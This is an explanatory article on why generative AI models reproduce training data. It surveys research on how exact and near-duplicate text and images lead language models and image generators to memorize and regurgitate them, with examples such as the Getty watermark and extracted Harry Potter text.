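# Watermarks, Verbatim Copying and Duplicated Data: What They Show About Memorization in AI Models

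## Memorization, copying and duplicated data: the basic terms

Generative AI models are programs that produce text, computer code or pictures after training on very large collections of the same kind of material. Their output is usually new, in the sense that no single item in the collection contains it, but sometimes they reproduce a piece of the collection.

A user of Stable Diffusion, Stability AI's image generator, asked for a "photo of two girls hugging" and got a picture with something like a Getty Images watermark across it. Smith (2025), the judge in the London trade mark and copyright case *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited*, included the picture among the evidence. GitHub (2021) reported that its programming assistant, Copilot, had suggested starting an empty file with the GNU General Public License, a standard legal text that appeared more than 700,000 times in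 the training data. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) gave Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B the first few words of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and got back nearly the whole book.

A watermark, in this context, is the visible mark that a stock-photo agency lays over its preview pictures. Getty's is a grey translucent banner with the company's name on it and the photographer's name underneath, and customers get a clean copy only by paying for a license. (The word also names hidden signals that some developers add to AI output so that software can recognize it later. That is a separate subject.)

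Repetition in the training data is the leading explanation for the watermark and the license. The novel is harder to explain. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, list duplication among the known causes of such copying but find no general account of when and why a model retains one text and not another.

### How training works

A language model handles text as tokens, which are whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple computing units with connections between them. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit influences another. The weights start out random. Training software then runs passages of text through the network, which at each position assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software adjusts the weights slightly so that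 the token that actually follows would get a higher probability next time. After many such adjustments, the weights reflect which tokens tend to follow which. For example, a model trained on fairy tales will probably rank "time" first after "once upon a" (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024, *The Files are in the Computer*).

To generate text, software repeatedly picks one token using the network's probabilities, adds it to the text so far, and feeds the longer text back into the network. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same output each time. Sampling draws tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, so the output varies.

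Stable Diffusion was trained on captioned pictures to predict noise rather than words. The experts for both sides in the Getty case agreed on how this training works. The software converts each picture into a compressed form, adds a random amount of noise, and has the network predict the noise, using the caption as another input. It then adjusts the weights to improve the prediction. Since the trained network can tell noise from picture, it can also remove noise. To generate a picture, the software starts with pure random noise and removes it in steps, using the user's prompt in place of the caption.

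Training software processes the data in small groups, or batches, and adjusts the model's weights once per batch. One full pass through the dataset is an epoch. A single picture has only a limited effect because the other pictures in its batch may change the weights in other directions, and the software doesn't use it again until the next epoch unless the dataset contains another copy. The Getty experts said that the main cause of memorization was presumably duplication, either from such extra copies or from too many epochs.

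The aim of training is generalization, which means good performance on new inputs. To generalize, a network has to learn patterns that many items share. An overfitted network makes small errors on its training data and large ones on anything new, because its weights record individual items instead of those shared patterns. The experts agreed that a model that generalizes well can still have memorized some of its training data, since it can use most of its weights for general patterns and some for particular items. The size of the weights limits how much a model can memorize. The weights of the early Stable Diffusion versions fill a file of 3.44 gigabytes, while a dataset used in training them takes up around 220 terabytes, so the weights can hold some of the pictures but not all of them.

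### Memorization, regurgitation and extraction

Cooper and Grimmelmann wrote their definitions for lawyers, who had been using "memorization" to mean several things. By their definition, a model has memorized a piece of training data if someone could reconstruct from the model, by any means, a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that piece. Memorization is therefore a property of the model's weights, whether or not anyone ever prompts the model. Regurgitation occurs when the model generates a near-exact copy of training material, whether or not the user wanted one. Extraction is the narrower case in which a user tries to get such a copy and succeeds. Copilot regurgitated license text that nobody had sought, while the *Harry Potter* experiment was extraction. Lemley and Cooper, however, use "regurgitation" only for copying that the user did not intend.

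*The Files are in the Computer* gives two examples that show the difference between memorization and generalization. When researchers prompted Stable Diffusion with the name "Ann Graham Lotz", it generated a photograph of her that was grainier and slightly shifted but obviously the same as one in the training set, which is memorization. Someone else used OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 3 to make pictures of Darth Vader in a bicycle accident in Telford. Anyone would recognize the character, but no training picture shows the scene, and Cooper and Grimmelmann class the result as generalization.

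The rule is hard to apply to watermarks. Researchers who study image models normally compare whole pictures, and by that test a newly generated photograph with a Getty watermark may match nothing in the training set, even though the watermark itself is a copy. A workable definition therefore has to allow for a model memorizing only part of an item.

If a model regurgitates a long, distinctive passage, it must have memorized it, provided the passage was not in the prompt, because the words could then only have come from the model's weights. The prompt has to be ruled out because a program that repeats its input can output any newspaper article without having memorized it.

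Failing to extract a text from a model does not show that the model hasn't memorized it. Lemley and Cooper tried the *Harry Potter* procedure on Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*, which was also in Llama's training data. They tried prompts of various lengths and never got Kadrey's text, although one output included names of his characters that the prompt had not mentioned. So the weights hold some information about the book, but the failed extraction doesn't show whether they also hold some of its sentences.

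### Exact duplicates, near-duplicates and repeated fragments

Repetition in a dataset takes three forms, and they lead to different kinds of copying.

| Form | What recurs | In text | In images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact duplicate | A whole item, identical each time | One news article collected from two web addresses, the same to the last comma | One photograph on two websites, the same in every pixel |
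| Near-duplicate | A whole item with small differences | Coursework for a robotics class that people uploaded in different variations | One photograph before and after cropping |
| Repeated fragment | A part, inside items that otherwise differ | The GNU General Public License at the top of many unrelated programs | The Getty Images watermark across many unrelated photographs |

Training reinforces whatever stays constant from one occurrence to the next. In the Getty case, the experts reasoned that a model trained on many copies of a single watermarked picture would memorize the whole picture. To produce the watermark by itself, a model probably needs to train on varied watermarked pictures with varied captions.

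An item's place in the table depends on the unit of comparison. A copy of the GNU license saved as its own file is an exact duplicate of every other such file. If the same text is pasted into a program, it is a repeated fragment, and a search for identical files will miss it. Deduplication (finding and removing duplicates and near-duplicates before training) therefore has to start with choosing which units to compare.

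Many repeated fragments of text are boilerplate, meaning standard wording such as licenses, legal notices and page templates. Wikipedia contains a lot of it. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) reports one template that appears word for word on about 80 pages about provincial boards, and another that recurs across the yearly lists of films submitted for an Academy Award. One of those lists dates from January 2026, after the training cutoff of the models tested. Text from it still appeared in the extraction results because the older lists had used the same wording since at least 2012.

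A new page can contain old text, which complicates the question of whether an item was in the training data. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) address this by fixing a sequence length, a measure of difference (such as the number of changed characters) and a tolerance for that difference. A sequence is a member of the training data if the data contain any sequence of that length within the tolerance. Otherwise it is a non-member. Leaving out one document therefore does not make a sequence a non-member if a close match remains elsewhere in the data.

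With the tolerance at zero, only exact matches count, which is often too strict. Llama's version of *Harry Potter* was a 99.2 percent match for the British text that Lemley and Cooper compared it with, and most of the differences were formatting and American spelling.

Checking membership also requires access to the training data. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) covers only three models because its method needs a complete, public training set, which most models with downloadable weights lack. Even when the data are public, searching them takes a lot of computing. Indexing the roughly six trillion tokens in the training set of OLMo 3 32B, one of the three models, took 60,000 to 70,000 processor hours.

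### The probability of a long copy

Since a language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, it also assigns one to any whole sequence. The calculation multiplies the probabilities of the tokens in turn, each taken with the prompt and all the earlier tokens already in place. For a sequence of n tokens y₁, y₂, … yₙ after a prompt p:

P(y₁ … yₙ | p) = P(y₁ | p) × P(y₂ | p, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | p, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

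The vertical bar means "given". The result is the generation probability, the chance that the model produces exactly this sequence after this prompt. One run of the known text through the network gives every factor, so finding this probability doesn't require sampling thousands of outputs.

Products like this shrink quickly as the sequence gets longer. Suppose a passage has 50 tokens, or a few lines of prose. If each token has a probability of 0.99, the whole sequence has a probability of 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61, so more than half of all attempts reproduce the text exactly. Even at 0.9 per token, the probability falls to 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005, which is roughly one attempt in 200. A single unlikely token has a similar effect. With 49 tokens at 0.99 and one at 0.01, the probability is about 0.006. Over 1,000 tokens at 0.99 each, the chance of an exact copy is about one in 23,000.

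To reproduce a long passage verbatim under sampling, a model must give the correct next token a probability close to 1 at almost every step. Ordinary prose is rarely that predictable, because the writer could nearly always have chosen other words. A high probability for a long passage is therefore strong evidence of memorization. For a quotation from *The Great Gatsby*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues calculated a generation probability of about 35 percent with the model Llama 1 30B, which means it would take fewer than three attempts on average to get the quotation word for word.

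Greedy decoding only requires the right token to be the most probable one at each step. A token with a probability of 0.4 can meet that requirement if the remaining 0.6 is split among other tokens. A model can therefore reproduce a passage verbatim every time under greedy decoding, even if the passage has a small generation probability under sampling.

Researchers usually look for memorized text with the prefix test. They give the model the first part (often 50 tokens) of a passage from a training document and check whether the model continues with the true next tokens (often another 50). They record either whether the greedy output matches or the probability that the model generates the true continuation.

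A match between a model's output and its training data does not prove memorization, so researchers have to decide which matches count. The Stanford AI Lab describes a string of medical abbreviations that the language model Pythia 6.9B continued exactly as in its training data, where the continuation occurs only once. An earlier version of the model, saved before training had reached that string, gave the same continuation. The abbreviations have standard expansions, and other medical writing was apparently enough to make them predictable.

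## How repeated text becomes text a model can recite

### Where the repetition comes from

Web crawlers visit the same addresses repeatedly, and each visit can add another copy of a page to a training set. *Dolma* (2024), which documents an open dataset of three trillion tokens, notes that several online newspapers carry the same article and that an author's byline appears on everything they write. *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel, 2022) adds quotations and advertisements. Programmers also copy whole codebases to start new projects and paste example code between them. *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (Hernandez, Brown and colleagues, 2022) suggests that this copying may have affected its own tests on Python code. Famous texts also appear on many sites, such as Martin Luther King's "I Have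 a Dream" speech, the example given in *Privacy Issues in Large Language Models* (2023).

The Allen Institute for AI, which developed OLMo 3, had 38.7 billion English web documents left after its first quality filters. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that 67 percent of them were surplus exact copies. Most passages occur once or a few times, but a small number occur thousands of times. Kandpal and colleagues examined OpenWebText and C4, two web datasets whose builders had already removed duplicate documents. Both still contained millions of 400-character sequences that occurred ten or more times, and a few sequences occurred tens of thousands of times.

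Some repetition is deliberate. After clearing out the accidental copies, the OLMo 3 developers put copies of their best material back in. They sorted web pages by topic, scored them for quality, and repeated the high scorers up to seven times. In the example that *Olmo 3* gives, the bottom 40 percent of pages drop out and the top 5 percent appear seven times each. The developers also changed the balance between sources, as the token counts for the main training stage show (the last column is the ratio of the two before it):

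| Source | Tokens available | Tokens used | Average uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 8.14 trillion | 4.51 trillion | 0.55 |
| Academic PDFs | 972 billion | 805 billion | 0.83 |
| Program code | 137 billion | 409 billion | 3.0 |
| Mathematical web pages | 34.1 billion | 152 billion | 4.5 |
| Papers with LaTeX source | 21.4 billion | 50.8 billion | 2.4 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 billion | 2.51 billion | 0.68 |

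Wikipedia, which one might expect to find near the top of such a list, gets less than one full pass in this stage.

Developers repeat data because good text is scarce. Many rely on a finding by Muennighoff and colleagues, summarized in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), that a few passes over a fixed dataset improve a model nearly as much as the same amount of fresh text, after which the benefit of further passes falls off sharply. *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026) reports that the progress of SmolLM2, a small open model, levelled off early, at around ten passes over its mathematics data. Repetition is also common in fine-tuning, a later and much smaller stage of training on example questions and answers. OLMo 3 goes through more than two million such examples twice, and Llama 3's developers report "multiple epochs".

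### What one more copy does during training

Researchers measure how badly a model predicts a text by its loss. For one token, the loss is −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A token with a probability of 0.99 has a loss of 0.01, and one with a probability of 0.1 has a loss of 2.3. If L is the average loss per token over a passage of n tokens, the generation probability of the whole passage is

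P = e^(−nL)

Hernandez and colleagues put the loss of a model with 800 million parameters (weights) at roughly 2.0 per token on ordinary text. At that loss, the model has a probability of e^(−100), or less than one in 10⁴³, of producing a given 50-token passage. The loss on the passage has to fall to about 0.014 per token for the model to produce it in half of all attempts.

Training on a passage once lowers the model's loss on it, though the other passages in the batch limit the effect. In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) inserted a new text into one batch while training partly trained versions of Pythia, a family of open language models. They continued training for 200 steps and tested recall every ten steps. Recall peaked 25 to 100 steps after the exposure, probably because the training software carries part of each adjustment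 into later steps. Even then, with 128 sequences in a batch, Pythia 6.9B could recite only about 12 tokens of the text on average. The models memorized less when batches were larger, and Pythia's original training used batches of 1,024.

After a model trains on a passage, later batches move the weights in other directions and undo some of the drop in loss on that passage. If another copy arrives before the loss has risen all the way back, training starts from a lower loss than the first time and lowers it further. How much of the passage the model retains therefore depends on how often it appears and how much other text comes between copies.

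The exponent in the formula makes the last part of this process look sudden, because a modest improvement in prediction across all the tokens can turn a passage that never appears into one that appears regularly. A 50-token passage with an average loss of 0.5 per token has a probability of about one in 72 billion, so nobody will ever see the model produce it. At an average loss of 0.1, the probability is about one in 150, and at 0.02 it is more than one in three.

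### Two ways to plot recall against copies

In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) ran the prefix test on GPT-Neo, a family of four models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters. The models' training set, The Pile, is public, so the researchers could count how often each sequence occurred in it. They drew about 500,000 sequences of 50 to 500 tokens, taking up to 1,000 for each combination of length and number of copies so that heavily repeated text was well represented. They prompted the models with all but the last 50 tokens of each sequence and counted it as extractable if the greedy output matched those 50 tokens exactly.

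The share of extractable sequences rose log-linearly with the number of copies, from 2 up to about 900, meaning that each tenfold increase in copies added the same number of percentage points. The share also rose log-linearly with model size, by 19 points for every tenfold increase, and with prompt length. The largest model completed 33 percent of the sequences correctly after a 50-token prompt and 65 percent after a 450-token prompt. These percentages come from a sample full of repeated text. For The Pile as a whole, Carlini and colleagues estimated that the largest model had memorized at least 1 percent.

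Most of GPT-Neo's recall must come from its training on The Pile, rather than from the general improvement in predicting text that comes with model size. GPT-2, an older family of models trained on a different collection of web pages, completed about 6 percent of the same prompts correctly, while the GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40 percent. GPT-2's successes were mostly number sequences, repetitions of a few tokens and common phrases.

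Kandpal and colleagues had models with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters generate large amounts of text without any prompt from the training data, then counted how often 100-character sequences from that data appeared in the output. A sequence with ten copies in the data appeared about 1,000 times as often as a sequence with one copy. If a model reproduced the frequencies in its training data, the ratio would be ten. The models almost never generated sequences that occurred only once in the data.

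The thousandfold increase and the gentle straight line are compatible because the two experiments measured different quantities. Kandpal and colleagues measured a rate, which can grow by a large factor and still be tiny. Carlini and colleagues measured the share of sequences that pass a test, which cannot exceed 100 percent and changes only when a sequence goes from failing to passing. Suppose extra copies raise the probability of a 50-token passage from 10⁻³⁰ to 10⁻²⁷. Its expected rate of appearance rises a thousandfold, but the average probability per token rises only from about 0.25 to 0.29. Greedy decoding will probably still choose a wrong token somewhere, in which case the passage fails the prefix test both times. The prefix test also supplies the opening of the passage, while in free generation the model has to produce the opening too, and extra copies make that more likely.

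In the unprompted experiment, training for twice as many epochs tripled the output of training sequences, regardless of how many copies each had. If the thousandfold increase from ten times as many copies reflects a steady trend, doubling the copies of one sequence should multiply its output by about eight (2³, since 10³ is 1,000). Doubling the epochs also doubles the exposures to that sequence, but it doubles the exposures to everything else too, and it seems to increase output less. That would fit a process in which the sequence's share of the training data matters as well as the number of exposures.

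Kandpal and colleagues also tested cause and effect more directly, using two models with 1.5 billion parameters that another team had trained. One was trained on C4 and the other on a version of C4 without its repeated passages of 50 tokens or more. In a million samples from each, the second model produced about 20 times less training text. Duplication also made copied passages easier to identify through membership inference, which scores a passage for how likely it is to come from the training data. The researchers tried three methods and reported the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a method scores a random training passage above a random passage from elsewhere. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUC reached 0.90 for passages with many copies and stayed close to 0.5 for passages with only one.

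### Experiments that control the number of copies

Apart from the C4 comparison, these results come from text that happened to repeat. Such text tends to differ in other ways, for example by being simpler or more formulaic, and that alone could make it easier to recite. The counts are also unreliable. *Mosaic Memory* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2024) reports that almost 30 percent of the repeated sequences in The Pile also had at least one variant with no more than four tokens changed, and 10 percent had as many of these variants as exact copies. Counting only exact copies therefore understates how often such sequences are repeated.

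Huang and colleagues avoided both problems by inserting the text themselves. They collected 100 passages of 256 tokens from web pages newer than Pythia's training data, and checked that none shared 50 or more characters with it. They trained two versions of a model from the same saved state and on the same data, but added the new passages to one version's data at fixed intervals, so any difference in recall between the two had to come from the insertions.

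Later checkpoints of a model memorized longer stretches of text than earlier ones after the same number of copies. Pythia 2.8B memorized more after 20 copies than Pythia 160M did after 40. The models usually memorized less of a passage when its tokens were shuffled into nonsense, although the nonsense was more distinctive. A model that predicts language well seems to have less left to memorize, because it can already guess many tokens in an ordinary passage easily.

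Huang and colleagues found support for this inside the models. While a model was reciting a passage, they replaced the internal values it had computed for a token of the prompt with values from unrelated text. If the next word of the recitation depended on that token, it should have changed. Some words changed and others did not, and fewer changed later in the recitation. The models were therefore producing part of the "memorized" text by ordinary prediction, which also makes it hard to delete a memorized passage from a model without harming its general ability.

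### What an altered copy contributes

In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) measured how much near-duplicates contribute to memorization. For each of a set of artificial 100-token passages, they tossed a coin to decide whether to add the passage and a set of altered copies to the further training of an existing model or leave them all out. They then tested how well membership inference could tell the included passages from the others. In separate runs they used one exact copy, two exact copies and so on, so that they could express the effect of the altered copies as an equivalent number of exact ones.

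With 10 of the 100 tokens replaced at random, a copy added 0.60 to 0.65 times as much to memorization as an exact copy, with Google's Gemma-2B and the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo at the two ends of that range. Two such copies therefore add more than one exact copy. With half the tokens replaced, a copy still added 0.13 to 0.19 times as much as an exact one. The other two models, from Microsoft and Meta, gave similar results.

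Insertions reduced memorization even less than replacements did. When the researchers cut the passage into pieces of 20 tokens and put one random token between neighbouring pieces, the copy was worth 0.83. With ten random tokens in each gap, it was worth 0.70. The same pieces scattered separately through the training data were worth a total of 0.48, so the models were evidently connecting pieces across the gaps. Replacements that preserved the passage's meaning helped only slightly more than random ones, which suggests that meaning mattered much less than wording.

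These values measure how detectable a passage is, which requires less memorization than reciting it, but Shilov and colleagues found a similar pattern when they had a model generate the passages under greedy decoding. In their earlier experiment, a model fine-tuned on ten exact copies of a passage gave an AUC of 0.90. Replacing four tokens in each copy after the first lowered the AUC to 0.87, and replacing 32 lowered it to 0.68. A single copy gave 0.59.

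In real datasets, altered copies can contribute more to memorization than exact ones. Shilov and colleagues examined SlimPajama, a large training set whose builders had removed duplicate documents. They found that a sequence with 1,000 exact copies had, on average, another 3,000 copies with about a tenth of the text changed. They estimate that each altered copy contributes 0.6 to 0.8 times as much as an exact copy. If the contributions simply add up, which nobody has tested at such numbers, the altered copies have the effect of another 1,800 to 2,400 exact copies, and a search for identical text would find only about a third of the effective total.

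### Corpus size and timing

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) applied the controlled approach to entire training runs. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters from scratch, on either 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of web text. They inserted book passages, Wikipedia passages, biographies and test questions into the training data for some of the runs, randomly assigning each item to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. They first deleted 7,540 documents that matched the inserted items, so that these counts would be accurate.

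With the same number of copies, the models trained on 500 billion tokens memorized less than those trained on 100 billion. Copies in the larger corpus are on average five times as far apart, so the model trains on more unrelated text between them. The number of copies therefore means little without knowing the size of the dataset. Larger models again memorized more, and did so from fewer copies.

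Wei and colleagues tested the effect of timing by giving 1-billion-parameter models all the inserted items within one part of training. When the items appeared only in the first quarter, the finished model had not memorized them, and versions saved during training show the recall fading. When they appeared only in the last quarter, the model remembered more than if the same copies had been spread over the whole run. This supports a 2023 prediction by the developers of Pythia that text from late in training would be easier to recall, though their first tests found no effect of order. *Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers should study training, cites later work with better methods that confirmed the prediction.

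After its main training, OLMo 3 goes through a shorter second stage that includes high-quality web pages and PDFs from the first. The model therefore trains on those documents again close to the end, when, given this finding, the extra exposure should leave the strongest trace.

How many copies a model needs also depends on how memorization is tested. For the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, Wei and colleagues found a measurable drop in loss on Wikipedia passages after four copies, but exact recitation rose clearly only at 16. After 16 copies of a biography, the same model could fill in a missing personal detail with nearly 100 percent accuracy if the prompt contained most of the rest of the biography and the model only had to choose among candidate answers. Accuracy was considerably lower when the prompt contained only the person's name. At high copy numbers, the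 model answered these name-only questions better if it had trained on many paraphrases of a biography instead of identical copies. Rewording seems to help a model retain a fact in usable form, even though identical wording helps it recite the text.

Differences in scale limit how well these numbers apply to current models. The 2022 experiments used models with at most 6 billion parameters. Llama 3 trained on 15 trillion tokens, 30 times the larger Hubble corpus. A larger corpus should weaken the effect of each copy and a larger model should strengthen it, but the experiments do not show the net effect at that size. They establish the direction of each effect much better than the number of copies a particular model needs before it can recite a text.

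### Can a model memorize text it has seen once?

Huang and colleagues think that most apparent cases are illusions. In a sample of sequences that Pythia 6.9B could recite, 94 percent had occurred at least once in every five million training examples. They went through the remaining 6 percent by hand and found four explanations:

- Templates made up 54 percent. The wording is standard, and the prompt usually supplies the parts that vary.
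- Another 21 percent were variants of other texts, with differences in spacing, punctuation or wording that had hidden the other copies from the search.
- In 17 percent the text followed a pattern that the prompt had already started, such as a numbered sequence.
- The last 8 percent combined common phrases according to a rule that was visible in the prompt.

So either the text had occurred more often than the count suggested, or the model could produce it without having seen it. In the second case, a version of the model saved before the text appeared in training could already produce it, as with the medical abbreviations that the Stanford AI Lab described. Huang and colleagues conclude from this and from their single-exposure experiment that a model of Pythia's size is extremely unlikely to memorize an arbitrary passage after seeing it once.

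Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025) disagree in *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*. They tracked sequences from early in the training of two open models, Pythia 1B and Amber 7B. To exclude trivial patterns, they kept only text that a compression program could not shrink much, and they counted a sequence as repeated if 30 or more consecutive tokens of it appeared elsewhere. Many sequences that passed as unique under this test stayed in memory. Recall of a sequence could get worse and later recover without further training on it, and small random changes to the weights sometimes brought back text that had seemed lost.

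The weak point is the count of copies. The printed examples include a chatbot's notice, in Spanish, that most Ubuntu help channels use English, and a blog's disclaimer telling readers to check product claims with the manufacturer. The model reproduced the disclaimer's advice almost perfectly at each stage of training, but it never produced the next sentence, which says that the blog has no conflicts of interest. One would expect this if many blogs had used slightly different versions of the same advice. A search for 30 matching tokens in a row would miss a variant with one token changed in every 25, but according to the measurements of Shilov and colleagues, that variant would still add most of what an exact copy adds to memorization. If the model kept encountering such variants during training, that would also explain why the recall did not fade. The experiments with altered weights do show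 that a model can hold text that it fails to produce at a given moment, however it learned that text.

One exposure can still have a weaker effect. In *Hubble*, a single copy of a test question raised accuracy on three of the inserted test sets. But those tests ask for a short answer or a choice among a few options, so a small shift in probability can decide the result, unlike in a 50-token recitation. For ordinary prose, the evidence so far favours Huang and colleagues' view that exact recall of a long passage takes repetition, some of which may be hidden in near-duplicates.

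### Damage to general performance

Memorizing repeated text can make a model perform worse on new text. Hernandez and colleagues trained models on 100 billion tokens each. In one series, 90 percent of the tokens came from text that appeared once, and the other 10 percent came from a small subset that was repeated many times. They varied the size of the subset, and with it the number of repeats. A model with 800 million parameters did worst when 0.1 percent of the data appeared 100 times. Its performance on new text fell nearly to that of a model with 340 million parameters.

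Both fewer repeats and many more repeats did less damage. The researchers' explanation is that a large subset with few repeats is too much to memorize, while a tiny subset with thousands of repeats takes up little room in the weights. In between, the model can memorize the subset, but only by using much of its capacity. Their rough arithmetic shows why training would push a model to do this. If a model starts with a loss of 2.0 on all the data, then memorizes the repeated tenth perfectly while its loss on the rest rises to 2.2, its average loss falls to 0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98. Training lowers the average loss, so it favours memorizing the repeated text even when the model gets worse on the rest.

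Training on repeated text made the models better at reciting from their weights, but it badly damaged their ability to copy from a prompt, which suffered most. The researchers put the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* into the prompt several times and measured how well a model predicted the next repetition. When 3 percent of the training tokens were repeats, at the most harmful frequency, models did as badly as models a third of their size trained without the repeats. On ordinary text, the damage was equivalent to shrinking the model by at most 15 percent. The damage coincided with a weakening of induction heads, which are parts of the network that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of the token that followed it. In one very small model, the probability of completing the name "Potters" correctly near the end of the paragraph fell from over 97 percent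 to under 4 percent, although the name had already appeared several times.

From these curves, Hernandez and colleagues extrapolated that even two passes over some data might harm models with hundreds of billions of parameters. They noted that this assumed only 100 billion training tokens and that the real effect would probably be smaller. Developers have since repeated data more freely than the warning would suggest. OLMo 3's training data, for example, includes seven copies of its best web pages. The inserted items in *Hubble*, some of which appeared 256 times, did not measurably harm general performance, but they made up only 0.08 percent of the tokens in the smaller corpus. Neither case has the combination that caused harm in the 2022 experiments, in which a small subset appeared about a hundred times and took up a tenth of the training run.

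## Why image generators copy whole pictures

Repetition also leads image generators to copy, but the effect depends on the captions paired with the pictures in training. A text-to-image model is much more likely to reproduce a picture that recurs with the same caption than one that recurs with many different captions.

### One caption, one picture

Stable Diffusion's network learns to predict, with the help of a caption, the random noise ε that software has mixed into a picture x. A number a, between 0 and 1, sets the proportions:

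noisy picture = √a · x + √(1 − a) · ε

A network that predicts the noise ε also predicts the original picture x, because subtracting the predicted noise from the noisy input and rescaling the result gives an estimate of x. Training minimizes the squared error, and the guess with the smallest expected squared error is an average. An ideal network would therefore predict the average of the training pictures that fit the caption and the noisy input, weighted by how likely each is to be the original.

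Generation starts from pure noise, which contains no information about any picture, so at first the caption alone determines the average. If thousands of different photographs share a caption such as "dog on a beach", their average is a blur, and the starting noise influences which details emerge later. But suppose a caption occurs 200 times in the training data, 198 of them with the same photograph. The average is then 99 percent that photograph, and nearly every attempt reproduces it, whatever the starting noise.

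A network that solved the training task perfectly would copy everything, since a caption that occurs only once also has only one picture. It would copy even without captions. Shah, Kalavasis and colleagues (2026) explain in *Does Generation Require Memorization?* that the perfect solution pulls a noisy picture toward the training pictures, most strongly toward the nearest, until it turns into one of them. Image generators make new pictures only because real training falls short of that solution. Repeated examples carry more weight in training, as *TACO* (2026) notes, so the network comes closer to the perfect solution for caption-picture pairs that are repeated.

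Kim, Kim and Lee (2025), in *How Diffusion Models Memorize*, worked out how close the network has to get. Let L be its expected loss on a pair at the noisiest step, and r the largest distance from the training picture that still counts as a copy. Assuming ideal predictions and a very small a, the chance that the first prediction is already a copy is at least about

1 − ((1 − a) / a) · L / r²

If a is 0.005, the formula guarantees nothing unless L is below r²/199, so the guarantee covers only pairs with an unusually low loss. *Fingerprinting Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Collapsed Generation* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a matching pattern in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Training examples whose captions gave nearly the same output every time were about 12.5 times as likely as normal examples to have a loss below 0.02 at a medium noise level.

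Text-to-image software usually exaggerates the caption's effect through a technique called classifier-free guidance. At each step the network makes one prediction with the caption (c) and one without it (u), and the software combines them:

guided prediction = u + g · (c − u)

Stable Diffusion often uses a guidance scale, g, of 7.5. At the first step, the prediction made without the caption, u, is close to the average of the whole training set, because the network has neither a caption nor a visible picture to narrow it down. If the prediction made with the caption, c, is a memorized picture, the guided prediction moves away from that average by 7.5 times the difference between the two. This leaves a strong trace of the memorized picture in the next step's input, so u starts to move toward it too. If c and u both match the memorized picture at the last step, their difference is zero and the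 output is a copy.

### Searching Stable Diffusion for copies

In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) used this agreement between outputs to find copies. They studied Stable Diffusion 1.4, which has 890 million parameters and was trained on 160 million pictures. Comparing every pair of pictures pixel by pixel would have taken too much computing, so they used CLIP, a network that turns each picture into a short list of numbers, and counted pictures with similar numbers as near-duplicates. They then generated 500 images from the caption of each of the 350,000 most duplicated pictures, 175 million images in all.

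For most captions, different starting noise gives visibly different images. The researchers therefore flagged a caption if at least 10 of its 500 images were nearly identical to one another. Their first distance measure matched many unrelated images that only shared a grey background, so they divided each image into 16 tiles and used the distance between the worst-matching pair of tiles.

Finally, the researchers compared the flagged images with the training set. They found 94 copies within a fixed pixel distance, and 109 when they included copies recognized by eye. Most of the copied pictures had at least 100 near-duplicates in the training data. A hundred duplicates is a lot for one picture, but it is less than one in a million of the training pictures. Of the copied pictures, 58 percent were photographs of a recognizable person, 17 percent were products for sale, and 14 percent were logos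 or posters.

The search covered only heavily duplicated pictures, so it could hardly have found copies of rare ones. Nasr and colleagues therefore also tried the 10,000 pictures that differed most from their nearest neighbours in the training set, and Stable Diffusion copied none of them. Imagen, a Google model with 2 billion parameters, copied 3 of the 500 most unusual pictures in its own training set, each of which occurred there only once. It also copied 23 of its 1,000 most duplicated pictures. The researchers concluded that Imagen memorizes more than Stable Diffusion, and they pointed to its size, longer training and smaller dataset. The results for unusual pictures support that conclusion. The results for duplicated pictures are weaker evidence, because Imagen's top 1,000 were probably more heavily duplicated than Stable Diffusion's top 350,000.

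Duplication alone isn't enough to make an image generator copy a picture. Nasr and colleagues selected pictures that were duplicated in the training data, and Stable Diffusion copied only about one in 3,200 of them.

### Captions as keys

In *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models*, Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2023) examined whether captions help explain copying. They searched 8 million pictures from LAION, the public web collection behind Stable Diffusion's training data, and found about 50 that each appeared at least 250 times. When they gave Stable Diffusion 1.4 the captions of these pictures, it copied some of them, but only those whose duplicates also had similar captions.

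They then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on small datasets so they could control the captions. To measure copying, they used a network designed to detect copied images to score how similar each output was to its closest training picture. They reported the score that only 5 percent of outputs exceeded.

In one experiment, only the type of caption varied. The model copied least when every picture had the caption "An image", and most when each picture had its own description. Captions of six random tokens per picture led to less copying than descriptions did, even though they were just as distinctive. Captions seem to help the model retrieve a particular picture, and they work best when they are specific and also fit the picture.

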